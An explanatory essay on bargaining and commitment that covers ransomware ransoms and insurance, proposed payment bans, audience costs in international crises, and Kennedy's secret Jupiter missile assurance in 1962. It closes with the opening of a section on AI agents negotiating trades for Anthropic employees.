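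It is hard for victims to hide what they can pay when the attacker can search their files. Tom Meurs told Computer Weekly that ransomware criminals often look for insurance documents to help set their demands. Hack and Wu advise companies to keep such documents off any server an attacker could reach, and never to mention their insurance during talks.

### Fallbacks that do not raise the price

A fallback raises the ransom when it gives the victim more money to pay with, but lowers it when it makes refusing less painful. A working backup, for example, lowers the ransom because the victim can restore its files without the attacker's key.

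In the Dutch data, 11 percent of victims with fully recoverable backups paid, compared with 27 percent of those with no backups. The University of Twente's *Ransomware UT PhD offers new insights on size willingness to pay* reports that recoverable backups make a victim "27 times less likely" to pay. That figure appears to be a ratio of odds after controls, which would reduce an even chance of paying to just under 4 percent. But backups don't prevent attackers from publishing stolen data.

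Insurance can raise or lower the ransom a company would be willing to pay, depending on what it covers. Suppose a company would lose $1 million by rebuilding its systems without the decryption key. The table shows the highest ransom that would cost the company no more than rebuilding.

| Insurance | Company's cost of rebuilding | Highest ransom it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $1 million |
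| Covers 80% of a ransom only | $1 million | $5 million |
| Covers 80% of either cost | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Covers 80% of rebuilding only | $200,000 | $200,000 |

If its insurance covers only ransoms, the company pays a fifth of the ransom itself, so a $5 million ransom costs it $1 million. If the insurance covers only rebuilding, the company would refuse to pay a ransom above $200,000. An attacker who read the second policy would learn that there was less to gain.

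The example assumes that the company alone decides. An insurer with a say would object to contributing $4 million towards a ransom when rebuilding would cost $1 million. Meurs and colleagues recommend that insurers offer more cover for lost business than for ransoms, or make customers pay part of any ransom themselves. They think cover for both may explain why insured victims are no more likely to pay than uninsured ones.

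### Banning payment

A government can try to remove the victim's fallback by making payment illegal. On 3 December 2026, the British government said it would ban ransom payments by public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure. The ban is not yet law, but the government plans to include it in the National Security Bill. The main argument for the ban, given in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), is that criminals will not bother with attacks that bring in no money.

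A ban works like the house buyer's bet, and it too can influence only people who know about it. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government will tell infrastructure companies privately whether the ban covers them but, citing security, will not publish a full list. The government's spokesperson did not answer when asked how a ban could deter attackers who don't know which victims it covers.

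Attackers can recognise a hospital or council, but they may not know whether the ban covers a private company that supplies essential services. Without a public list of the companies covered, any company could claim to be one of them, so attackers would have little reason to believe those telling the truth.

Attackers may doubt that a government would enforce a ban on ransom payments against a hospital whose patients were in danger. Governments that refuse concessions to hostage-takers face the same doubt.

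Martin notes that experts have questioned whether the ban would affect criminals who attack any organisation they can get into. Hack and Wu give a simple example in which each attack costs $50 and a $100,000 ransom leaves the attacker with $72,000 after fees. One payment would then cover 1,440 attacks, so the attacker would have little reason to check who was allowed to pay. Real attacks usually cost more, and criminals who spend weeks on one large target have a stronger reason to avoid organisations that cannot pay.

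North Carolina banned state and local government bodies from paying ransoms in 2021, and Florida did the same in 2022. In 2024, a ransomware group attacked Florida's health department and published stolen data. One attack doesn't show whether the bans reduced the number of attacks. A fair test would compare attacks on public bodies in these states with attacks on similar bodies elsewhere, before and after the laws.

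Victims have been refusing more often, even where payment is legal. According to the incident response company Coveware, 23 percent of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025 (Paganini, 2025, *Ransomware payments hit record low*). Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the rate fell to a new low in the second quarter of 2026, and that only 15 percent paid when attackers had stolen data without encrypting it. Coveware thinks victims have become more worried about what attackers will do after being paid.

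The research company Chainalysis, using different data, also found a sharp fall in the share of victims who pay. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports its estimates as 63 percent in 2024 and 29 percent in 2025. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* puts total payments in 2025 at about $820 million, which Chainalysis expects to revise to $900 million. Because the number of attacks rose by half, attackers earned between a third and two fifths less per attack than in 2024.

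So attacks have not yet fallen, even though more victims refuse to pay. Attackers may even have tried harder to make up for the lost income. Refusals may still deter attacks, which might have risen further if more victims had paid. A well-enforced ban on payments would also cut attackers' income from the organisations it covers much more sharply than voluntary refusals do.

Meurs and colleagues oppose a complete ban because it could ruin victims who have no working backups, and they worry that criminals would find other ways to profit from stolen data. They prefer a tax on ransoms or a legal cap. Under a cap, a victim could tell the attackers that the law forbids it to pay more, like the buyer's agent whose board had authorised only $16,000. A cap would still allow a deal, but attackers might treat it like a known insurance limit and refuse to accept less from any victim who could afford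 it.

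## Public threats and the cost of backing down

National leaders in a dispute with another state can rarely point to a constraint like a legal cap on ransoms, because no court would enforce a promise to go to war. But they can make a threat in public, so that voters will think less of them if they back down. Many political scientists believe that this penalty, called an audience cost, makes threats more credible. If so, a leader who can back down without losing voters' approval bargains from a weaker position.

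Surveys consistently find that voters punish leaders for empty threats. There is much less evidence that foreign opponents take advantage of leaders who can back down with little penalty.

### How a public threat could work

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side tries to outlast the other. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

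The leader suffers this penalty in addition to whatever they lose by conceding the disputed territory or policy. The loss from the concession itself is the same whether the leader concedes on the first day or after a month of threats, so it gives the leader no new reason to stand firm as the crisis continues.

Suppose a leader gets 40 if the opponent gives way, 0 from conceding quietly and −20 from a war. The leader would rather concede than fight. The leader then threatens war in public, after which backing down would mean a loss of 30 at home. Retreat (−30) is now worse than war (−20), so the leader would fight. An opponent who knows this and wants to avoid a war should give way.

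A public threat can also reveal how willing a leader already was to fight. Suppose another leader values war at −50 and so would still back down if the opponent resisted, losing 30. If the opponent gives way with probability p, the bluff brings 40p − 30(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. If there were no penalty for backing down, the leader would gain on average from bluffing at any chance of success. Audience costs therefore discourage some bluffs, which gives opponents more reason to believe the threats that leaders do make.

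Before either leader learns how determined the other is, both may have made public threats they can't back down from. They could then fight over something that neither would originally have gone to war for.

Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Military strength and interests that both sides can observe do not directly affect who backs down once a crisis begins, because leaders have already considered them in deciding to enter it. Voters can remove a democratic leader, so democracies should have an advantage over dictatorships.

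### What voters think of empty threats

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments to provide the first direct evidence of audience costs. Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to use force against the invader but never did. American troops stayed home in both versions, so any difference in approval of the president came from the threat.

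The empty threat reduced support for the president by 16 percentage points. Tomz varied the invader's type of government, motives and power, and the American interests at stake, and found audience costs across a wide range of conditions. These costs were larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

Perhaps voters simply want leaders to keep their word. If so, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) reasoned in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, voters should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and later joins it. In an online experiment, 2,226 Americans each read one of six versions of a similar story, with about 370 people per version.

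| President's first statement | What the president did next | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Will stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Will send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out | 29% |
| Will send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |
| Will send troops if the attack continues | Sent troops | 53% |
| Will stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| Will stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |

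The president lost 22 points for backing out of a threat, compared with staying out from the start. The loss was 12 points for promising to stay out of the war and then fighting, compared with threatening to fight and then doing so. Voters can therefore make it somewhat harder for a leader to break a promise of restraint, as well as a threat.

Once a president has made a threat, carrying it out gets 53 percent approval and abandoning it gets 29 percent. But Levy and colleagues didn't tell people how the intervention turned out, and a costly defeat would presumably be less popular. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck compared backing down with the other options, including war, and found that in some circumstances a president would lose more approval by backing down than by fighting a war the country would not win.

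Approval rose to 65 percent, however, when the president backed down after learning that involvement was not in the national interest and military experts agreed. That was 14 points higher than for a president who had never made a threat. If leaders could always find such a reason, their threats would do little to commit them to act. But in a real crisis, the opposition might dispute the new information, which the survey presented as fact.

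### Leaders who leave themselves a way out

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They found no clear case in which a leader threatened military action that the public opposed and the public then punished the leader for not following through. Such a case would have been the most convincing evidence of audience costs.

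One reason is that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to keep them from backing down. Snyder and Borghard cite a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat that committed a leader who wasn't already committed. Leaders warned of unspecified "grave consequences" far more often than they threatened a particular military response. Those who issued a clear ultimatum had almost always already decided to fight.

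Vague threats are useful because leaders enter a crisis without knowing how far the other side will go. A vague threat lets them test the opponent's resolve and still retreat if that resolve is stronger than expected. They can argue that the threat didn't cover what the opponent did, or that a boycott or a larger defence budget was the response they had promised. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there.

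Snyder and Borghard also argue that voters care more about the policy than about whether the leader has been consistent, so public disagreement with a concession can be mistaken for an audience cost. When Britain and France confronted each other over Fashoda, on the Nile, in 1898, the British government published its uncompromising diplomatic correspondence, and observers thought this had left it unable to back down. But the public was already furious about French encroachment, and hardliners in the cabinet were pressing the more flexible prime minister, Lord Salisbury, to stand firm. Conceding would probably have hurt him politically even if the correspondence had stayed secret.

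Voters may also punish a leader for failing to defend the country's honour, even if the leader never made a threat. A leader who is completely free to back down in theory may therefore have little freedom to do so in practice.

Snyder and Borghard thought an audience cost should have been easiest to find in the Suez crisis of 1956, because its ultimatum was so clear. They class it as a case where a democratic government backed down and its public did not punish it. They suspect that surveys exaggerate the penalty by drawing attention to a broken threat that people might hardly notice among other news.

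### The threats that leaders never make

Supporters of the theory reply that punishment should be rare even if audience costs are large, because leaders avoid threats that they might have to abandon. Suppose ten leaders are tempted to bluff. Seven would lose 30 points of approval if they backed down, and three would lose only 5. If the seven make no threats and the other three bluff and back down, historians can observe only those three and will put the typical cost at 5 points, although the average for all ten is 22.5.

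Snyder and Borghard accept that this selection problem matters but think the reply goes too far. If a threat carried no risk of punishment, it couldn't persuade anyone. Leaders also sometimes fail to carry out threats, and historians can study what happens to them.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, tried to estimate the costs from countries' behaviour instead. They used a structural model, which describes a situation as a game with unknown payoffs, and looked for the payoffs that best explain the choices countries made.

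The data covered 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007. Each month, each country in a pair takes a peaceful action, a crisis-level action such as a threat, or a war-level action such as an attack. The more hostile of the two countries' actions sets the level of conflict for the next month. A country incurs its audience cost if it acts less aggressively than the current level while its opponent maintains or raises that level.

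The model must fit both how often countries start disputes and how often they back down. If a country keeps standing firm when peace would otherwise suit it better, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco attribute part of this behaviour to a high audience cost for backing down. They also allow for other influences, including military strength, trade and the costs of mobilising. Countries in the model value a payoff next month at 90 percent of the same payoff now, so they may accept an audience cost today if they expect a lasting peace to follow.

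The estimates imply that backing down hurts every country in the study. Democracies have larger audience costs on average, but South Korea's are similar to North Korea's. Democracies with long-standing rivals tend to have smaller audience costs than other democracies, perhaps because voters give leaders more leeway in a dangerous region.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco then calculated how behaviour in the model would change if one country's audience cost rose. They counted each pair of countries twice, raising one country's audience cost the first time and the other's the second.

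| Effect of raising one country's audience cost | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| That country backs down less often | 78% |
| Its opponent backs down more often | 75% |
| That country starts disputes more often | 81% |
| Its opponent starts disputes less often | 84% |
| The two countries are more likely to be at peace | 65% |

These percentages measure how common each effect is, not how large. On balance, higher audience costs bring more peace, because opponents become reluctant to start disputes. When both countries' costs rise together, peace becomes more likely in 80 percent of pairs.

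The 75 percent figure comes from a model in which each country knows the other's audience cost and plans around it. Within that model, the figure seems to support the claim that opponents take advantage of leaders who can back down with little political damage. If raising a country's audience cost makes its opponent concede more, lowering it should make the opponent concede less. The figure can't show that real governments behave this way.

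In the model, a country also incurs a penalty whenever it retreats before its opponent does, even if its leader never issued a threat. The estimates may therefore include damage to the country's reputation abroad as well as punishment by voters. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco deliberately do not specify the source of the penalty, and they warn that their estimates are not comparable with the approval ratings in surveys.

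### When both sides make public demands

Public commitments become less attractive when the other side can make them too. In *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar (2005) studied negotiators who can each announce a demand before talks begin. The negotiators then take turns making offers, and either one suffers politically for accepting less than they demanded.

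A negotiator who makes a public demand gains leverage. But when backing down would hurt both sides about equally, they make demands so high that no agreement can satisfy both. Each side would be better off if neither had made a public demand.

A simplified example shows why leaders make public demands anyway. Leaders A and B are dividing 100 points and get nothing without a deal. Each can publicly demand 60 or say nothing. A leader who settles for less than the demand loses half a point at home for every point of shortfall.

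This example assumes that A and B settle where moving one more point from A to B would lower A's payoff by the same percentage as it would raise B's. This is the rule behind the Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction of how two parties will divide a gain. Without public demands, they split the 100 points equally.

If only A demands 60, A can get it. If A gave up one point, it would lose that point plus half a point at home, a total of 1.5 out of 60, or 2.5 percent. B would gain one point on top of its 40, which is also 2.5 percent, so neither can push the other any further. If both demand 60, they are in the same position and split the 100 equally. Each then gets 10 less than it demanded and loses 5 at home.

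The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B says nothing | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A says nothing | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A demands 60 | 60, 40 | 45, 45 |

A does better by demanding 60 whatever B does, getting 60 instead of 50 if B doesn't demand 60, and 45 instead of 40 if B does. The same is true of B, so both demand 60 and end up with 45 each when they could have had 50, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Leventoğlu and Tarar see this as a reason for leaders to negotiate in secret, where neither has an audience to disappoint.

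The example also gives a rough estimate of how much a leader loses by staying flexible. By saying nothing instead of committing, A loses 5 points if B has made a public demand and 10 if B hasn't. But each leader is 5 points better off if both stay quiet than if both commit.

A leader could also answer a high demand with a lower one. If B has demanded 60 and A demands 48, the same rule gives A the full 48. B receives 52, which is 8 short of its demand, so it loses 4 at home and also ends up with 48. Both do better than if A had also demanded 60.

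### Leaving the opponent room to concede

Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, develops a formal version of Schelling's theory in which moderate demands can be more effective than extreme ones. Two bargainers announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each bargainer decides whether to hold out or accept what the other's demand leaves them. Accepting brings an additional penalty, which rises with the gap between the demands. If both hold out, they try again in the next round, but a later deal is worth less to them.

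Suppose B demands all 100 points and A demands 10, so their demands exceed the total by 10. If B concedes, B gets the 90 points A didn't demand but loses one point for each point of the excess, which leaves 80. If B holds out, the best possible result is to get all 100 in the next round. Suppose that would be worth 70 to B today. B should therefore concede. A has no reason to concede, because A would get nothing and incur a penalty as well.

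If A demands 50 instead, B would keep 50 points by conceding but lose 50 for backing down, for a total of zero. B may now prefer to hold out. In general, if A demands z, B gets 100 − 2z by conceding, which is more than 70 only if z is below 15. A can therefore be certain of a concession only if it demands less than 15. When A asks for less, B loses less by backing down, and so is less committed to its own demand.

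A's moderate demand works because A will not accept less after making it. In the ultimatum experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen, responders also did well with visible commitments to a little over half of the money. A bargainer who opens at 10 and is known to accept 5 would be in a much weaker position.

Higher concession costs still help the bargainer who bears them. If conceding costs B two points for each point of the gap, A must demand less than 10 to be sure of a concession. Dutta also works out which divisions are possible when the bargainers know each other well enough to avoid any plan that leaves both worse off than another they could follow. Let a and b be A's and B's costs per point conceded. If the two are equally patient, B's share divided by A's must lie between b/(1 + a) and (1 + b)/a.

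| A's cost per point | B's cost per point | A's possible share of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33 to 67 |
| 10 | 10 | 48 to 52 |
| 20 | 10 | 65 to 68 |

When voters on both sides punish concessions severely, the ratio between the two punishments almost completely determines the split. A leader whose voters punish concessions twice as severely as the opponent's voters do gets about two thirds.

In this version, high costs of backing down on both sides do no harm, because the bargainers choose compatible demands immediately and never have to back down. Two governments in a crisis may not find compatible demands so quickly. When Dutta drops the assumption that the bargainers know each other well, some begin with extreme demands and reduce them over several rounds, losing value through delay.

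Dutta's bargainers can also lower their demands after a failed round without penalty, whereas in Leventoğlu and Tarar's model the original public demand still binds them. Dutta defends this assumption with the example of talks between Canada and the United States over Arctic waters from 1985 to 1988. Canada publicly claimed sovereignty, and its voters came to see the dispute as a challenge to that claim, which left its negotiators little room to compromise. In a later round, they set the sovereignty question aside and could in effect retreat from the earlier demand more easily. Negotiators who can set an issue aside like this may have more flexibility than their public demands suggest.

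### How opponents respond

Voters' dislike of retreat matters in bargaining only if the other side knows about it and expects it to affect the leader's decision. Snyder and Borghard doubt that authoritarian leaders usually do. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is and to attribute its behaviour to its character instead of the pressures on it.

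In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) tested what the targets of a threat believe. In October 2025, they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a dispute in 2035 over an American military base. For half of the participants, a foreign leader threatened to remove the base by force if the United States didn't withdraw. The United States kept the base, and the foreign leader took no action.

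On average, the share of participants who expected the leader's own people to approve was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat than when the leader had made no threat. Before learning how the dispute ended, participants were also more likely to expect an attack if the leader had threatened one, by 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 points for a dictatorship.

The small difference between democracies and dictatorships was not statistically significant for either question. Americans apparently expect dictators to face consequences for backing down too, which weakens the argument that democracies have a bargaining advantage. But Takei and colleagues surveyed ordinary citizens, and experienced leaders may judge threats differently. The threats may also have seemed credible for reasons unrelated to the leader's audience, such as the country's reputation abroad.

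More importantly, participants never had to decide whether to give up the base, so we don't know whether a threat from a leader with high audience costs would have won more concessions than the same threat from a leader who could retreat freely. An experiment could test this by telling some participants that the leader's voters would forgive a retreat and others that the voters wouldn't, and then asking what the United States should offer.

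Leaders who repeatedly back down give their opponents better evidence of what they will do next. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf note in *Is There a Trump Effect?* that people of all parties in earlier studies disapproved of leaders who put their country's credibility at risk. A leader may still decide to back down and accept the disapproval, and other governments can see that happen.

In April 2025, President Donald Trump announced steep tariffs on most American trading partners, then suspended most of the increases a week later. China retaliated, and in May the two governments sharply cut the tariffs they had just imposed on each other. The European Union postponed its retaliation and in July accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports to the United States.

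China and the European Union had both seen the United States back down in April, but only China held out. It may have expected another retreat, but it was also able to hurt American industry by restricting exports of rare earth metals. A better test would compare what the same government offered before and after it saw the United States back down, at times when its other leverage was similar.

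## The secret missile trade of 1962

A leader who backs down can escape disapproval if voters never find out. In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy publicly demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba. Privately, he promised to take American missiles out of Turkey. The public saw only the Soviet retreat, and the promise stayed officially secret for about 25 years.

### A higher demand overnight

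Kennedy announced on 22 October that the Soviet missiles had to go, and imposed a naval blockade on Cuba. Four days later, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent him a letter suggesting that an American pledge not to invade Cuba would be enough. The next morning, in a public message that the JFK Library reproduces, Khrushchev also asked the United States to remove "its analogous means from Turkey", meaning 15 Jupiter nuclear missiles.

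The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017) traces the new demand partly to earlier hints that Washington would trade. On 23 October, two journalists met Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence agent, at the request of Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother. Bolshakov reported to Moscow that both had suggested exchanging the Jupiters for the missiles in Cuba. The president had apparently not approved this. He had said the day before that he would discuss Turkey only after the Soviets agreed to leave Cuba. On 24 October, the columnist Walter Lippmann suggested the same trade in print.

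If these hints prompted the second message, this is a clear case of exploitation, in which Khrushchev was ready to settle for a pledge, learned that he might get the Jupiters too, and demanded more. *Unsung Mediator*, Dorn and Pauk's study of UN Secretary-General U Thant's role, also finds that Khrushchev had come to believe he could get more. But he may have concluded this simply because the Americans had not yet attacked.

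The demand made war more likely. Turkey rejected it at once, and Khrushchev seemed to be preparing for a long argument while his missiles became operational. The same day, a Soviet missile shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba, and American military chiefs recommended a massive air strike.

### The private assurance

Kennedy's formal reply accepted the terms of Khrushchev's first letter and didn't mention Turkey. That evening, Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and told him privately that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey.

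Dobrynin (1962), in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, reported that he himself asked about the missiles in Turkey. Kennedy answered that if this was the only obstacle, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. He said that removing the missiles would take four to five months and that the president could say nothing about it in public. Kennedy also warned that the United States would bomb the Cuban bases if it had to, and asked for an answer the next day.

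McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, later wrote that Robert Kennedy was to tell the Soviets that any reference they made to the assurance would void it. Moscow therefore had a reason to keep quiet at least until the Jupiters were gone in April 1963.

The Kennedys also wanted nothing on paper. When Khrushchev restated the assurance in a private message, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), Robert Kennedy returned the letter. In the Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), he told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the letter misdescribed the conversation. According to Dobrynin's report of the same meeting, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding and refused only to put it in writing.

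American officials denied for decades that there had been a deal. In his *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), Robert Kennedy wrote that he had ruled out any "quid pro quo". Someone then crossed out by hand the sentence in which he mentioned four or five months. His memoir, *Thirteen Days*, published posthumously in 1969, gave a similar account. Twenty years later, its editor, Theodore Sorensen, admitted removing a "very explicit" statement that the Jupiters were part of the deal. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published these accounts together.

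The deal was in substance a trade, though the United States gave up little, because Robert Kennedy offered the assurance that the Jupiters would be withdrawn on condition that Khrushchev accepted the rest of the settlement. The American Interest still argues that this was not quite a trade, because the United States said it would withdraw the missiles anyway.

The assurance may also have been unnecessary. On the morning of 28 October, before Dobrynin's report arrived, Khrushchev told his colleagues in the Presidium, the Soviet leadership, that they had to retreat. Dorn and Pauk conclude that the report's warning and assurance both reinforced a decision he had already made. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein think the combination succeeded where threats alone might have failed, but the timing makes that harder to believe. The assurance may have mattered more afterwards,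 since it gave Khrushchev something to show the Presidium.

### The Cordier plan

Kennedy may have had a further fallback. In 1987, Rusk disclosed in a letter to a meeting of historians and former officials that Kennedy had told him to telephone Andrew Cordier, a former UN official at Columbia University. Rusk was to dictate a statement in which U Thant would propose removing both the Jupiters and the missiles in Cuba. Cordier would give U Thant the statement only after another signal, which Rusk never sent because Khrushchev gave way.

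The plan would have let Kennedy accept a public trade as a UN proposal without appearing to give in to a Soviet demand. He therefore had a series of offers on 27 October, and Moscow could see only some of them.

| What Kennedy would give | Known to Moscow | Known to the public |
|---|---|---|
| A pledge not to invade Cuba | Yes | Yes |
| The pledge, and unannounced removal of the Jupiters | Yes | No |
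| A public exchange of missiles, proposed by U Thant | No | No |

The evidence for the last row is thin. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Would Have Made '62 Swap With Khrushchev, Rusk Says*, only Kennedy, Rusk and Cordier knew of the plan, and Kennedy and Cordier were dead when Rusk described it. Rusk's account astonished former Kennedy advisers at the meeting. The historian Barton Bernstein qualified his interpretation of the plan with "if it was in fact Kennedy's strategy". Rusk called it one of several options, along with a tighter blockade, and said Kennedy would not necessarily have used it at once.

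Recordings of Kennedy's meetings make the story plausible. On 27 October, he told his advisers that to any rational person the Soviet proposal would "look like a very fair trade". He also worried about having to invade Cuba because he had refused to take the missiles out of Turkey. The recordings show that he was willing to consider a public trade, but they can't confirm that he gave Rusk the instruction.

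### Whom the secrecy protected

Keeping the Jupiter assurance secret could not have protected Kennedy's bargaining position with Moscow, because Moscow was the one party he told. At most, it stopped other governments from learning that pressure had worked. By contrast, if the Cordier plan existed, hiding it kept Khrushchev from waiting for a better offer.

Concern for allies explains more of the secrecy. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that announcing a withdrawal would "seriously tear apart NATO". He had an obvious reason to say so, since it gave a motive for secrecy other than embarrassment. But Bundy recalled that the officials who approved the message also feared the damage from a public bargain that seemed to sacrifice Turkey's interests. An American embassy telegram of 25 October, which Dorn and Pauk cite, reported that Turkey saw the Jupiters as a symbol of the alliance's determination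 to defend it.

Ray Garthoff, a former State Department specialist, later said that Turkey and the other allies did not greatly value the ageing missiles, but the telegram is better evidence of what Washington believed at the time. Kennedy saw that the trade could hurt NATO. He told his advisers that the alliance would also suffer if the United States rejected the trade and then had to attack Cuba.

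The Kennedys were also thinking about their standing at home. Dobrynin reported that Robert Kennedy feared a written record could do "irreparable harm" to his political career. The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) reports that the president assured his predecessors Dwight Eisenhower and Harry Truman that there was no deal over Turkey.

Kennedy also let Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, take the blame for suggesting a trade. *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (Kornbluh, 2022) describes how the press attacked Stevenson for having proposed one early in the crisis. A magazine article that December quoted an unnamed official as saying that "Adlai wanted a Munich". Correspondence between one of the article's writers and his editor, described on Portside, indicates that the official was Kennedy.

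Both explanations seem right, but for different periods. Fear of a split in NATO fits the decision on 27 October, when Turkey had just rejected the trade. Attacking Stevenson and editing a book seven years later, when the Jupiters were long gone, fit that fear less well and mostly protected reputations.

The secret misled Americans as well as their opponents. In *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, Bernstein (2012) notes that even Vice President Lyndon Johnson did not know of the deal. Bernstein asks whether Johnson, as president, would have been more flexible in Vietnam if he had known that Kennedy, famous for his toughness, had made a concession.

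### Public commitment and private diplomacy

The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *Audience Costs* (2012), doubted that public commitments explain how crises end. According to the political scientist Branislav Slantchev, who disagrees with him, Trachtenberg claims that democratic leaders could commit themselves publicly but prefer not to, that their opponents ignore such commitments when leaders do make them, and that other factors better explain the outcome.

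Kennedy did tie his hands over Cuba, and he regretted it. On 16 October, he told his advisers that he should have said in September that the United States didn't care about missiles there. Because he had said the United States would not allow them, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks. He seems to have worried at least partly about Moscow's reaction, which is not an audience cost.

Khrushchev's decision fits Trachtenberg's view better. According to Dorn and Pauk, he was alarmed by American forces being one step from war, hospitals preparing for casualties, and Fidel Castro's warning that an invasion was almost inevitable. None of these concerned what American voters would do to Kennedy. Kennedy's speech may still have made an invasion more believable. Kennedy also took trouble to hide his concession, which suggests he expected it to hurt him politically if it came out.

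*Efficient Secrecy* (Shuhei Kurizaki, 2007) uses a formal model to explain how private threats can work without public commitment. A public threat may be more believable, but a private one lets the target give in without public humiliation.

Suppose the target would lose 100 in a war, 30 by conceding, and another 30 at home if it conceded in public. After a public threat, the target believes the chance of an attack is 50 percent. It would then lose 50 on average by resisting and 60 by conceding, so it resists. After a private threat, it believes the chance is only 40 percent. It would then lose 40 on average by resisting and 30 by conceding, so it concedes, even though the private threat is less convincing.

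Robert Kennedy gave Dobrynin a deadline in private and called it "a request, and not an ultimatum". Dobrynin replied that his government would accept no ultimatums and that it was good the Americans realised it. But the Soviet missiles could not leave Cuba unnoticed, and Khrushchev had to announce his retreat on the radio, so only the American concession was really private.

### Offers to talk during a war

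Once a war has begun, even an offer to talk can look like a concession. In *The Costs of Conversation* (2019), Mastro argues that a state will be open to talks only if it thinks it has shown enough strength and resilience that the enemy won't take the offer as weakness, and believes the enemy has little capacity to escalate in response.

Mastro and Siegel (2023) put the argument into a formal model. In their account, when a silent state suddenly agrees to talk, its enemy might infer that the state has reduced its aims, lost confidence in victory, or become less willing to endure the fighting.

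One of Mastro's cases is North Vietnam. From 1965, as American bombing intensified, its government refused open talks unless the United States first stopped the bombing unconditionally. At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked towns and cities across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive. They suffered heavy losses but showed that years of bombing had not stopped them. On 31 March, President Johnson restricted the bombing and announced that he would not run for re-election. North Vietnam agreed to contacts three days later, and talks opened in Paris in May.

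North Vietnam now had reason to think that both conditions held. It had just shown that it could fight, and Johnson appeared unwilling to escalate much further. But Johnson had also granted part of what North Vietnam had been demanding, so the timing doesn't show whether North Vietnam was less afraid of looking weak or was responding to a better offer.

Other scholars put more weight on what talks can achieve. According to slides the research company NSI published on Mastro's argument (2019), Slantchev and others argue that states learn about each other by exchanging offers, while Todd Hall and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue that meeting face to face conveys intentions. A state that stays silent to avoid looking weak gives up both benefits.

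The theory also has an internal problem. If only states that feel strong offer to talk, an enemy who knows this should read an offer as a sign of confidence. Weak states would then have a reason to make offers too, and an offer would reveal little about whether the state making it was strong or weak.

The Cuban crisis falls outside Mastro's theory because the two governments were not at war. Still, each government could have escalated enormously, and both made offers. The danger of nuclear war apparently outweighed the fear of looking weak. Robert Kennedy also paired his concession with a warning of attack, which made the concession harder to mistake for surrender.

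### If Moscow had read the plan

Suppose Khrushchev valued the private deal at 40, a public trade at 60 and a war at −200. If he refused the private deal, Kennedy would offer the public trade with probability p, and otherwise there would be war. Refusing would be better for Khrushchev only if 60p − 200(1 − p) > 40, so p would have to be above about 92 percent. If failure had left both sides with nothing instead of leading to war, the threshold would have been two thirds, as in the earlier example of a demand for 60 and a fallback of 40.

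The threat of war therefore gave Kennedy some protection even if his secret leaked. A spy who found the statement in Cordier's desk could not have told Khrushchev that Kennedy was 92 percent certain to use it. But if Kennedy's instructions were to offer the public trade whenever Khrushchev refused the private one, and Khrushchev could have read them, he should have refused the private trade.

Kennedy also needed a private channel that carried only what he wanted Moscow to hear. The meetings with Bolshakov were private too, but they seem to have revealed Kennedy's willingness to trade missiles four days before he chose to offer the trade.

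## AI negotiators whose limits are known to the other side

In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. Each employee told Claude, the company's language model, what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned each employee's answers into instructions for a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents then advertised and haggled without consulting anyone. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), they closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

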